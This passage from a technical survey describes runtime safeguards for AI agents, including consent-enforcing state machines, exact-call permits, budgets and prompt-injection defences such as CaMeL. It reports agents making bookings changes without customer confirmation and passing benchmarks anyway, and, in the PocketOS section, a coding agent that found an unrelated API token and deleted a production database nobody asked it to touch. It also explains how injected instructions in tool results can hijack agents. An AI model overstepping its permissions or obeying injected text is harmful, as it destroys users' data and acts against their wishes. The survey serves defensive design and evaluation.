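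Both systems can still lose a reply, because the email or payment has to cross a network when the transaction commits. But this now happens once, at a known point, after the runtime has settled everything else. If Cordon crashes after sending something, it resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it leaves a record for a person to sort out. Atomix relies on idempotency keys, and its prototype guarantees them only within a single process. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions and the second keeps failing after the first has gone through, Atomix can only report which of them happened.

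Delaying effects also changes what the model may tell a customer. If a refund waits until the transaction ends, the tool can't truthfully return "done" before then. The refund contract would need a fifth outcome, "queued", with a rule that the agent may promise the refund but not confirm it. Some actions can't be delayed because the agent needs their results, such as a booking number, for its next step. Atomix therefore runs reversible actions immediately, although other people may see a reservation that it later cancels.

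## Declaring the order of actions: Concordat on airline bookings

Cordon and Atomix hold an agent's actions back until the task is settled, but some rules concern the order of the actions. An airline may require its agent to describe a change and get the customer's agreement before changing the booking. The cancellation tool's schema can't express this rule, because the same call with the same arguments is allowed only after the customer agrees. A precondition can express it if the runtime keeps track of what has already happened.

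### Typestate and session types

Programming languages have had ways to declare such rules since the 1980s. One of these, typestate, makes the operations available on an object depend on the object's current state. For example, a file can be read only while it is open. The compiler tracks the file's state through the code and, before the program runs, rejects a line that reads the file after an earlier line closed it.

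Session types specify the order of messages between programs. A type might declare that one program sends a number, receives true or false, and then stops. The compiler checks each program against its own side of the exchange, so a program that sends two numbers in a row fails to compile.

Both methods check code before it runs, which is impossible when a model writes each call as it goes. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) moves the check to run time. It presents a Python library in which the developer writes an agent as a class whose functions are the agent's tools. A label on each tool gives the state in which the tool may be called and the state or states it can lead to, depending on what it returns. For instance, an identity check leads to "verified" or "denied".

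The library builds a state machine from these labels and refuses it if some state is unreachable or has no route to an ending. Each turn then works as follows:

1. The runtime finds the tools that are legal in the current state and shows the model only those.
2. The model makes at most one call at a time, so that every call starts from the state the previous one left.
3. If the model calls any other tool, it gets an error before the tool's code runs, and the state stays the same.
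4. After a legal call, the state changes, and the result ends with a list of the actions now allowed.

Sikaroudi added that list because a model in the first live run stopped relying on a result once the tool that produced it was no longer available. The instructions now also explain that tools become available step by step. Without that explanation, the changing set of tools is like one of Meyer's hidden clauses.

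The developer can reserve some steps for people. The model can request approval for a refund, but only the application's approver can grant it. Concordat also checks agents that extend other agents. If a "fast refund" class adds a tool that skips the identity check and the approval, Concordat rejects the class and reports the skipped steps.

### Cancelling a booking

Sikaroudi's airline test used a very small state machine. Applied to a cancellation, it looks like this:

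```
CHATTING (the starting state)
  Tools:  look up, transfer to a human
  Customer's message contains "yes":  go to CONFIRMED
  Any other message:                  stay in CHATTING

CONFIRMED
  Tools:  look up, cancel, transfer to a human
  Customer's message contains "yes":  stay in CONFIRMED
  Any other message:                  go to CHATTING

ENDED
  A transfer to a human leads here. No tools.
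```

In one legal run, a customer asks to cancel a flight to Lisbon. The agent looks up the booking, explains that the refund will be 180 euros, and asks the customer to confirm. The customer replies "yes, please" ("yep" and "yeah" also count), the state changes to CONFIRMED, and the cancel tool appears in the model's list. The model calls it and the runtime cancels the booking.

In an illegal run, the customer replies "just do it and stop asking". The message contains no yes, so the state stays at CHATTING and the cancel tool stays off the list. If the model calls the tool anyway, the runtime returns an error and the booking is unchanged. The agent can ask again, and a yes then returns the conversation to the legal path.

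### Customers who push back

The test used the 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays the customer, as in τ²-bench, the successor that Reddy and colleagues used. The airline's policy requires explicit confirmation before any change.

Simulated customers usually say yes as soon as the agent asks, so Sikaroudi told them to push back the first time, without using the word "yes", and to confirm only if the agent asked again. An agent that asks twice can complete every task without breaking the rule.

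| Model and agent | Tasks passed | Unconfirmed changes | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | 112 of 128 | 50 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1, standard | 20 of 50 | 26 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1, Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three runs of the same tasks, some of which Sikaroudi lost to a usage quota. Concordat was certain to score zero unconfirmed changes, because the test that counts them is the same test that unlocks its tools, so the evidence comes from the standard agent's violations. Sikaroudi read the customer message that preceded each of 49 violations. In 47 cases, the customer pushed back or confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer said "go ahead", which many people would accept as a yes.

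In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and pushed back when asked to confirm. The standard agent made a new booking that nobody had requested, later changed the original one, and failed the task. The Concordat agent asked again and, after the customer confirmed, made the one correct change.

The differences in task success are small enough to be chance (p = 0.17 for Haiku and 0.80 for gpt-4.1), but that doesn't show that enforcement does no harm. With Haiku, 13 task-runs passed only with the standard agent and 6 only with Concordat. In 11 of those 13, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the agent's instructions, explaining that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer. The gpt-4.1 test came after this change, so its better result could be due to the instructions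 or to the model, since nobody has yet run the same model with and without the added sentences.

Customer pressure made a large difference. With cooperative customers, the standard Haiku agent confirmed every change, and both agents passed 44 of 50 tasks. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, also followed the rule in the 20 cooperative tasks it completed, but Sikaroudi didn't test it under pressure. Haiku is a small model and gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025, so how often the best current models would give in to pressure is still unknown.

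### Why the benchmark gave full marks

In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and 8 of those tasks still received full marks. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information, but it doesn't check whether the customer confirmed the change. If the customer wanted the Lisbon flight cancelled, the database is the same whether or not the agent waited for a yes, because the confirmation appears only in the conversation.

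Yao and colleagues pointed this out when they introduced the benchmark, giving the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's confirmation. They accepted the gap because comparing databases is fast and objective, and because the tasks were already hard enough. GPT-4o passed only about 35% of the airline tasks in 2024.

Other evaluations have found many more hidden violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reviewed airline and retail conversations by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and found that between 27% and 78% of the reported successes concealed a violation, depending on the model and domain. The count relies mainly on GPT-5 as judge and includes false statements to customers as well as forbidden actions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring conversations by Claude 3.5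 Sonnet. Most of the violations it found in Claude's conversations were harmless cases in which the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbid.

A developer can make missing confirmations visible by storing each confirmation with the change it approves. If every cancellation record must include the number of the message that approved it, an unconfirmed cancellation leaves a database that differs from the expected one, and even a simple comparison will detect it.

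### What a yes covers

The state machine can guarantee that the customer said yes before the change, but not that the yes was about the change. Sikaroudi gives the example "yes, but not that one", which would unlock the tools. So would a yes when the agent asks whether the customer has the booking number at hand. A button is more reliable than a search for a word, and the Model Context Protocol lets a tool's server ask the user for such a confirmation. But a customer can press a button without reading the text above it, and the text can be wrong. If the agent describes a refund of 180 euros when the fare allows only 80, a customer who presses the button has agreed to a refund they won't get.

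The state machine also doesn't connect the customer's yes to the arguments of the call. If the customer agrees to cancel the Lisbon flight, the model could cancel the Rome flight instead, because both calls are legal in CONFIRMED. A change to a booking doesn't end that state, so the model could cancel both flights after a single yes.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, close this gap with a permit for one exact call. Agenra is a language for agent permissions, with a runtime that checks every call. For the Lisbon flight, an approval would work like this:

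1. The runtime prepares the complete call, with the booking number and the refund, and shows it to the customer.
2. The customer's approval creates a permit that records the tool and every argument.
3. When the model makes a call, the runtime looks for an unused permit with the same tool and the same arguments. A call for the Rome flight has none, so the runtime refuses it.
4. If the call also passes the other rules, the runtime marks the permit as used and only then runs the tool.

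A call may run only if an issued, unused permit matches it exactly. In Agenra, the match also covers where the values came from, so an agent that rewrites an approved summary needs a new approval even if it happens to produce the same words.

The permit stays used even if the tool fails. This prevents the agent from acting twice on one approval, but it also means the agent would have to ask the customer again if a request were lost on its way to the airline. It would be better for the runtime to resend the approved call with the original idempotency key, since that is still the same action. Shivakumar and colleagues proved that every protected call uses up a matching permit, and they state that the runtime can't judge whether the approval was a good decision.

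Mismatched approvals have already caused faults in real products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 advisories about security flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 cases, the approval didn't cover the action the product carried out. In the other 5, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. A permit for an exact call deals with the first 12 cases, but the other 5 require another check when the action is carried out, for instance that the refund is still 180 euros.

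### Budgets

A permit is a budget of one call, but contracts can also limit tokens, money or the total number of calls. Concordat deducts every model response and tool call from the agent's budget, caps the next response at the remaining tokens, and stops the run when any part of the budget runs out. If an agent with 50,000 tokens delegates part of its work and passes on 20,000 tokens, it keeps 30,000. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could pass on −10,000 tokens and end up with 60,000. A minimum of zero in the input schema would have prevented this.

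*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that had no budget and kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, running up a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan's contracts limit each resource separately and set a maximum duration. An agent can't delegate budgets that add up to more than its own. In their experiments, token use in repetitive workflows fell by 90%, and no delegated budget exceeded its parent's. The saving depends on how long the agents would otherwise have continued, so it may not carry over to other work.

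The definitions also show how easy it is to define a limit inconsistently. An agent stays within its budget if it uses no more than the limit, but it violates the contract once its use reaches the limit. An agent that makes exactly 50 of its 50 permitted calls without finishing is therefore both within budget and in violation.

When calls use up permissions, the order of actions can matter where nobody intended it. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete file B once and file A once. The runtime checks the permissions in that order and uses the first one that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, although deleting both files was allowed before the change. It can also now delete A twice, which was forbidden. Agenra includes a check for such revisions.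 In a test on 51 of them, it approved all 21 that kept the existing tasks working and none of the 30 that broke one.

### Facts instead of states: ToolGate

Concordat records the whole conversation as the name of one state. ToolGate, the runtime that Liu and colleagues based on Hoare triples, keeps a table of trusted facts that holds more detail and can also enforce an order. If cancelling requires a fact that only the confirmation tool can supply, the confirmation has to come first. The fact can include the booking number and the refund, which ties the user's yes to the arguments of the cancellation call. The developer must also make sure that the cancellation removes the fact, or the same yes will allow the call again.

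In one of ToolGate's worked examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunshine, but its postcondition also requires the humidity, which the user hadn't asked about, so the runtime discards the result and tries another tool. An overly strict postcondition adds one extra call when the tool is a lookup, but after a cancellation it could lead the agent to repeat an action that had worked.

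Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on two large collections of tool tasks. With GPT-5.2, it passed between 85.5% and 93.0% of the tasks in the three parts of ToolBench, which was 2.5 to 3.3 points better than the strongest alternative. They also removed the checks one at a time on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, which uses live services:

| GPT-5.2 with ToolGate | Average success |
|---|---|
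| Both checks | 57.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% |
| Without either | 37.6% |

The runtime rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% for failing a precondition and 11.8% for failing a postcondition. Removing the postconditions still did more harm than removing the preconditions, probably because a tool usually reports a bad call itself, while a useless result can go unnoticed. In 6.3% of calls, the tool returned nothing useful, often with a success code. These tests measured how many tasks the agent finished, so they don't show how well ToolGate would enforce a rule about consent.

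### Proving each call in advance

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove that a call is safe before it runs. The contract states what must be true at every moment. The agent sends a formal proof with each call, and a runtime called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is routine even though finding one can be hard, so the agent does the difficult work without having to be trusted.

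Their example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros including fees, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. Let C(s) mean that state s satisfies all of these clauses, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting from s, could pass through state s′. The agent must prove that

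C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′)

and it must do so for every permitted state s that fits what it can see. It must also prove that at least one such s′ exists, since otherwise a call that the tool's description doesn't cover would pass automatically.

Suppose the agent has already committed 900 euros. It can prove that a suitable hotel costing up to 1,100 euros, fees included, keeps the total within 2,000. That statement is false for a hotel at 1,101 euros, so no proof exists and the Airlock refuses the call. The contract doesn't need a separate limit per night, and the agent can spend most of the money on one hotel.

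The airline's rule can take the same form. The state would record confirmations, and a clause would require every cancelled booking to have an earlier confirmation of that booking and its refund. For this rule alone, a proof adds little, because the runtime can check for a matching permit. Proofs are more useful when a call could have many outcomes, such as varying fees, or when prices may change before the call runs.

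Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold throughout the contract, even if the agent is malicious. They formalised the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as specified, and that the tools' descriptions include everything the tools can do. It also assumes that the Airlock's own control routine activates the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and never breaks them afterwards. If a hotel charges a fee that is missing from its booking tool's description, the agent can exceed the budget even with a valid proof.

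The system hasn't yet been tested on real tasks, so it is unknown how often an agent would find its proofs in time or what they would cost. For questions that no formula can settle, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties name an expert in advance, which may be a language model with a fixed prompt. The Airlock records the expert's answer, and asking again doesn't change it. An expert could also judge whether a customer's message amounted to consent, but the proof would then depend on that judgement. The clauses can also omit a requirement that matters. If the contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, the agent can prove every call correct and still book them for different dates.

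## A token that allowed too much: the PocketOS deletion, April 2026

Every safeguard in the airline examples depends on the agent's calls passing through one runtime. An agent that can run shell commands and finds a valid password can skip the runtime and send its request straight to the service. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent did this and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses.

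### From a staging task to a missing database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the loss a day later. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS used Railway, a cloud hosting company, and kept its data there on a volume, which is storage that a service can use like a disk. In Crane's account, the deletion went like this:

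1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix this by deleting a volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string that works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.
4. It sent Railway a single request with that token:

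```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production data. The backups disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. The newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

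Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery after two days. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his 27 April message saying that Railway had recovered the data.

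Crane places the deletion on Friday, 24 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives it as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

### The contract on the day

Railway published its side within days. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, sums up how the company's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, had always worked: "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". (A mutation is a request that changes something.) Written out in parts, the contract for this one was:

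```
REQUEST  volumeDelete, as of 24 April 2026

INPUT         the volume's id
PRECONDITION  a valid token, and nothing else
PERMISSION    everything the token's owner may do
EFFECT        deletes the volume and its data at once
OUTPUT        true or false
UNDO          none
```

Abdelwahab points out that build jobs and deployment scripts had relied on this arrangement. It suits them because they are the kind of caller Meyer had in mind. The API could not distinguish the agent's improvised call from one of theirs.

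The deletion request had a single input, so the API could not usefully check it. Railway distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment, such as staging or production. In the source code of Railway's command-line program, the request to detach a volume from a service includes both the volume and the environment, but the request to delete a volume includes only the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That answer is weak evidence of what happened before the deletion, for the same reason as the Gemini agent's apology. If it is accurate, a required environment field would have exposed the error, because the API could have compared "staging" with the volume's actual environment and refused the request.

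Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to a service. But according to Abdelwahab, it was an account token, the broadest kind, which works on everything its owner can reach. Railway had documented this in an August 2025 version of its *Public API Reference*, which says that a token not tied to a team has access to all of the user's resources. Crane complains that nothing warned him when he made the token. Abdelwahab largely concedes this, saying that the process didn't make clear which kind to choose and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work needed.

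The effect also depended on how the request arrived. Customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their services, but the same deletion through the API was immediate. The dashboard runs on the same API but took a different route through it. In an earlier engineering post, Abdelwahab describes the dashboard sending the server a batch of edits, which may include deleting a volume. A reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that only the dashboard's route had the grace period. Railway had put the safeguard on only one route to the deletion, which is the situation that complete mediation is meant to prevent.

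### Why the warning in the documentation didn't help

Ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the deletion request would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

The warning had already failed to protect another customer. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* having deleted production data with the same request. Two volumes were competing for the same place in a database service, and antjanlaban removed the wrong one. A Railway employee quoted the warning and explained that the 48-hour window, described on a different documentation page, applied only to the dashboard. Antjanlaban had meant to delete a volume and was mistaken about which one, so knowing that the deletion was permanent would not have corrected the mistake.

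The warning describes an effect, but no code ran a check because of it, so it could help only a caller who read it and then checked the target. By its own later account, the PocketOS agent hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. The warning was weaker even than Weng and colleagues' prompt-only constraints because it wasn't in the prompt.

The deletion entry was also incomplete because it didn't mention that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Railway mentions this in a list of caveats near the end of another page, *Backups*. A reader of the deletion entry could have concluded that a mistake would be serious but that the data could be restored from the backups. A contract should list the loss of the volume and the loss of its backups next to the request that causes them.

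### Who blamed whom

Crane leaves the question of the model's responsibility for a later post, but he stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, to head off the reply that he should have used a better one. In its "confession", the agent cited a rule against destructive git commands unless the user requests them, and wrote that it had broken that rule. Git is a version-control program, so the quoted rule doesn't literally cover a request to a hosting company. The agent applied it to the deletion only afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation. A broader rule might have worked better, but it would still have been advice in a prompt.

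Crane faults Cursor by citing the company's promise of guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production systems. He also lists earlier failures, including a bug in Cursor's read-only planning mode that a member of its team acknowledged in December 2025. Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had set Cursor to run shell commands without asking him first, which matters for judging Cursor. When Railway announced the recovery, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

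Crane's harshest criticism is of Railway, whose tokens he calls "effectively root", meaning that each has unlimited power. This is an overstatement, since Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds: a workspace token for one team's projects, a project token that can be limited to one environment, and a separate login system for outside apps. All of these limit where a caller may act. But Crane also wanted to limit what the caller may do there, and Railway offered no way to do that for stored API tokens.

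Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, at first replied that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and that the company had evals, or automated tests, for this. If he meant the tests that Abdelwahab describes, they cover Railway's own assistant, which also holds destructive changes for the user to review. Cursor's agent never used that assistant.

The two sides disagree about the backups too. Crane writes that Railway kept them in the volume itself, so one deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups' records, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. The recovery shows that some copy survived, though Abdelwahab doesn't specify which. On Saturday morning, however, Crane couldn't learn from either the dashboard or Railway's staff that the data still existed.

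Computing reports that some users on X thought Crane had trusted an agent with too much, and a reply in sungkhum's thread blamed the loss on keeping a production key "in a random file". Crane answers that he wouldn't have stored the token if he had known how much access it gave. That is a fair answer about the token, but it doesn't explain why a company with live bookings had no usable backup of its own from the previous three months.

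### Which remedies would have stopped the call

The proposals that followed mix two aims, preventing the deletion and surviving it.

| Remedy | Would it have stopped this call? |
|---|---|
| Token that works only for domains | Yes |
| Token for one workspace | No, if production was in that workspace |
| Token for one environment | Only if that environment was not production |
| Approval by a person, outside the agent's control | Yes, if the person noticed which volume it was |
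| Confirmation that the caller can supply | Probably not |
| Browser login instead of a stored token | Yes, if no other usable token was on the machine |
| Deletion reversible for 48 hours | No, but the data would have been recoverable |
| Backups stored separately | No, but less data would have been at risk |
| Published recovery times | No |
| Instructions telling the agent not to destroy things | They were in place and did not |

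Abdelwahab's claim that the right scope already existed is doubtful. Custom domains usually belong to the live service, so the narrowest token for Crane's job would probably have been a project token for production. Railway's *Public API* describes such a token as limited to one environment but mentions no limit on operations within it. Least privilege would have required a token that could only edit domains. A permission derived from the staging task would have been even narrower.

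Customers had asked for something close to this. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a thread started by mariocodesforfun, the reply was that a token inherits its owner's role, so a customer could invite a second user with fewer rights and use that user's token. This substitute works if one of the fixed roles matches the job.

In August 2026, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to protect production from agents. The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and that dimau should use Railway's Model Context Protocol server and instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. That kind of instruction had already failed to protect PocketOS. Railway's login system gives better protection, because apps that use it can request access as a viewer, a member or an administrator, and the user chooses which projects to share. These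 limits apply only while the agent uses that login, and it can use a stronger token instead if somebody has left one on the disk.

Until November 2026, only the person who had made a workspace token could see or revoke it. Administrators can now review all workspace tokens, which makes forgotten ones easier to find (Railway, *Changelog #0315*, 2026). The feature covers workspace tokens, but Crane's was an account token. Railway also had a similar fault in its own systems. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October attack in which an internal system accepted a credential that Railway had intended only for builds.

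A confirmation step works only if the agent can't complete or avoid it. Railway's command-line program asks "Are you sure" before it deletes a volume, but a caller can skip the question with the flag `--yes`. If the user has turned on two-factor authentication, the program also requires a one-time code, which an agent can't easily guess. But according to its source code, the program checks the one-time code first and then sends a deletion request that contains only the volume's id. The PocketOS agent wrote its own request, so it never ran the program that makes these checks.

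A newer rule has the same weakness. According to Railway's command reference, the program refuses to delete a single file from a volume when an AI agent runs the command. The reference lists no such refusal for deleting the whole volume. Even with such a refusal, an agent could call the API directly. These checks belong on the server, which receives every request, and an approval should cover the exact call, as Agenra's permits do.

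Railway's main change was to the API. Since the week of the incident, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, a volume deleted through the API stays recoverable for 48 hours, and the company now delays deleting the volume's backups too. This is probably the most valuable remedy on the list, because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, on the customer choosing the right token or on anyone reading the documentation. It would not have kept PocketOS running. Railway describes a volume in this state as effectively frozen, so the rental firms would still have lost access until somebody restored it. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, but the 48-hour window wouldn't protect a volume that nobody looks at for three days.

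The delay also has a drawback. In May 2026 a customer on the free plan described, in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, how a deleted volume still counted against the plan's limits and prevented a new installation. Railway doesn't let customers shorten the wait. This is inconvenient for someone who is sure they want the volume deleted, but an agent that was just as sure could also use any option to skip the delay.

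### "Deleted", but still on the list

The new delay changed what a successful deletion means, but the API's reply stayed the same. In August 2026, meirelon reported a volume that seemed impossible to remove, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. Meirelon had moved a database to another region and deleted the old service, which left its volume with no service attached. The dashboard shows each volume on its service's card, so this one didn't appear. The command-line program printed that it had deleted the volume, and the API returned `true`, but both still listed the volume as "READY" afterwards.

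Meirelon tried again through the API, then attached the volume to a new service and deleted the volume from there. Meirelon then deleted the new service in two ways. After five methods, meirelon concluded that Railway was reporting success for a request that did nothing. Railway's support bot explained that the deletion had worked the first time. Railway had emailed a link for restoring the volume within its 48-hour window.

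alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, went through much the same sequence that month. The attempts included typing the volume's name into a warning about destructive changes, and ended with a request for Railway's staff to delete the volume by hand. The answer was again that it was already due for removal.

Nobody lost data in either case, but the loop is dangerous for an agent. Alfer-svg's unwanted volume was called "postgres-volume-R-MM", and the same project had a live production database on a volume called "postgres-volume". If deletion seems to keep failing, the caller will try broader methods, and each attempt is another chance to pick the wrong name, as antjanlaban had done.

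The output had no "queued" state, which would have meant that Railway had accepted the deletion but the volume still existed and its owner could restore it. The refund contract needed the same state once a transaction could hold a payment back. Because the call could return only `true` or `false`, `true` could mean either that the volume was gone or that it would be deleted in 48 hours. A caller who took it to mean "gone" and then checked the list, as a careful agent should, found the volume still listed, which suggested that the call had failed.

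Railway's software did report pending deletions, but in response to a different request. In the source code of version 5.6.1 of the command-line program, the list command can show whether a volume is awaiting deletion and on what date it will be deleted. The delete command prints only that the volume is deleted or, in machine-readable format, returns only the volume's ID. Meirelon had queried the API for the volume's state and its service, and neither field covers pending deletion, so the state was "READY" even though the volume was due for removal.

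Meirelon suggested the wording "queued for deletion — retained for 48h" and wrote that it would have ended the search at the first attempt. A reply for programs could carry the same facts:

```
OUTCOME     queued
VOLUME      name, and the environments it belongs to
REMOVAL AT  date and time
UNTIL THEN  listed and frozen; the owner can restore it
REPEAT      returns this same reply and the same removal time
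```

The last line settles whether a second request restarts the 48 hours, which Railway's answers to the two users left open. "Frozen" also matters because other commands behave differently on a volume in that state. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer trying to get data back received a message that a volume had been detached, while the list still showed it attached. That success message was false, unlike the ones for the deletions. The outcome should have been "refused", with the pending deletion as the reason.

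Railway's later guidance for agents on errors and retries contains a similar ambiguity. Railway says a caller should assume that a mutation ran if the server returns status code 200, which normally means success. But Railway also returns 200 when it denies a request for lack of permission, and it reports the denial in a separate list of errors. The denial's code in that list is INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR, which is also used for unexpected faults, so only the message text distinguishes the two. An agent that mistakes a denial for a fault may retry, or look for another credential that works, as the PocketOS agent did after its mismatch.

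The switch to recoverable deletion changed the postcondition of `volumeDelete`, so a script that deletes a volume to make room for a new one could now fail at the next step. Railway's guidance would not count this as a breaking change, because it also states that "the schema is the contract", and `volumeDelete` still takes the same id and returns the same type of value. Gym's maintainers faced a similar choice and deliberately broke old code so that its authors would notice. Railway could avoid breaking old code by adding a second deletion request that returns the fuller reply, since its guidance says that adding to the schema never breaks an existing request. It could then mark the old request as deprecated, which is how it already retires parts of its API.

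## Permissions when tool results cannot be trusted: CaMeL and Haven

The PocketOS agent acted on its own bad guess, but other people can also mislead an agent through the results of its tools. For example, if an assistant reads its user's email and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model may obey. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model follows instructions in the text a tool returns as if they came from the user.

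Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. In both cases, trusted instructions and untrusted text arrive in one stream. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by setting the structure of a command before inserting the visitor's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this defense relies on the database language's grammar, and ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data.

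Training a model to resist prompt injection makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't rule them out. In one set of tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 63.0% of the time when the attacker had a hundred.

### Valid calls that nobody wanted

A call that forwards a user's inbox would pass most of the checks in a typical contract, because the arguments fit the schema, the login is valid, and the user is allowed to send email. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a case that is even harder to notice, where the attacker changes one sensitive argument but not the agent's choice of tool. If a user asks an agent to pay the electricity bill and planted text changes the account number, the payment tool still receives an ordinary payment call. A narrower token would have saved PocketOS's data,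 but it doesn't help here because the task requires permission to pay.

To refuse this call, the runtime needs two facts that the call doesn't contain: what the user asked for and where the account number came from.

### One email request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track of both. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process in detail:

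1. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model. This model has no tools and must answer in a declared format.
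4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function inspects the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In Willison's example, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The plan looks roughly like this:

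```
message = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", message,
                     format=EMAIL_ADDRESS)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at 10")
```

Anyone can send the user an email, so the interpreter labels `message` as untrusted, and `address` inherits the label. The policy allows `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted. If the reading model finds an address marked as trusted in the user's settings, the reminder is sent.

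Suppose the message contains the instruction to forward the inbox. The instruction may fool the reading model, but that model can't call a tool, and the plan contains only one email with a fixed text. The attacker can at most make the reading model return the wrong address. Under Willison's original two-model design, the reminder would then have gone to the attacker. CaMeL's policy catches the unknown address, and the runtime can ask the user before sending anything.

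The user gets the same question if Bob really has a new address. Both addresses come from the same email and have the same label, so the policy can't distinguish them.

CaMeL also depends on the output part of the contract. Its planner has to write code to handle a tool's reply before the tool returns it, whereas an ordinary agent can work out the structure from the reply itself. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add output schemas to every tool description in their tests, as CaMeL's developers had done.

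### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test is *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 629 security test cases and 97 tasks in office work, banking, Slack messages and travel. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the original evaluation, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within CaMeL's stated scope succeeded.

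Later reruns found a much higher cost. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code and ran the full benchmark. All 629 attacks failed, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, against 59 for SecureClaw's own system. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off:

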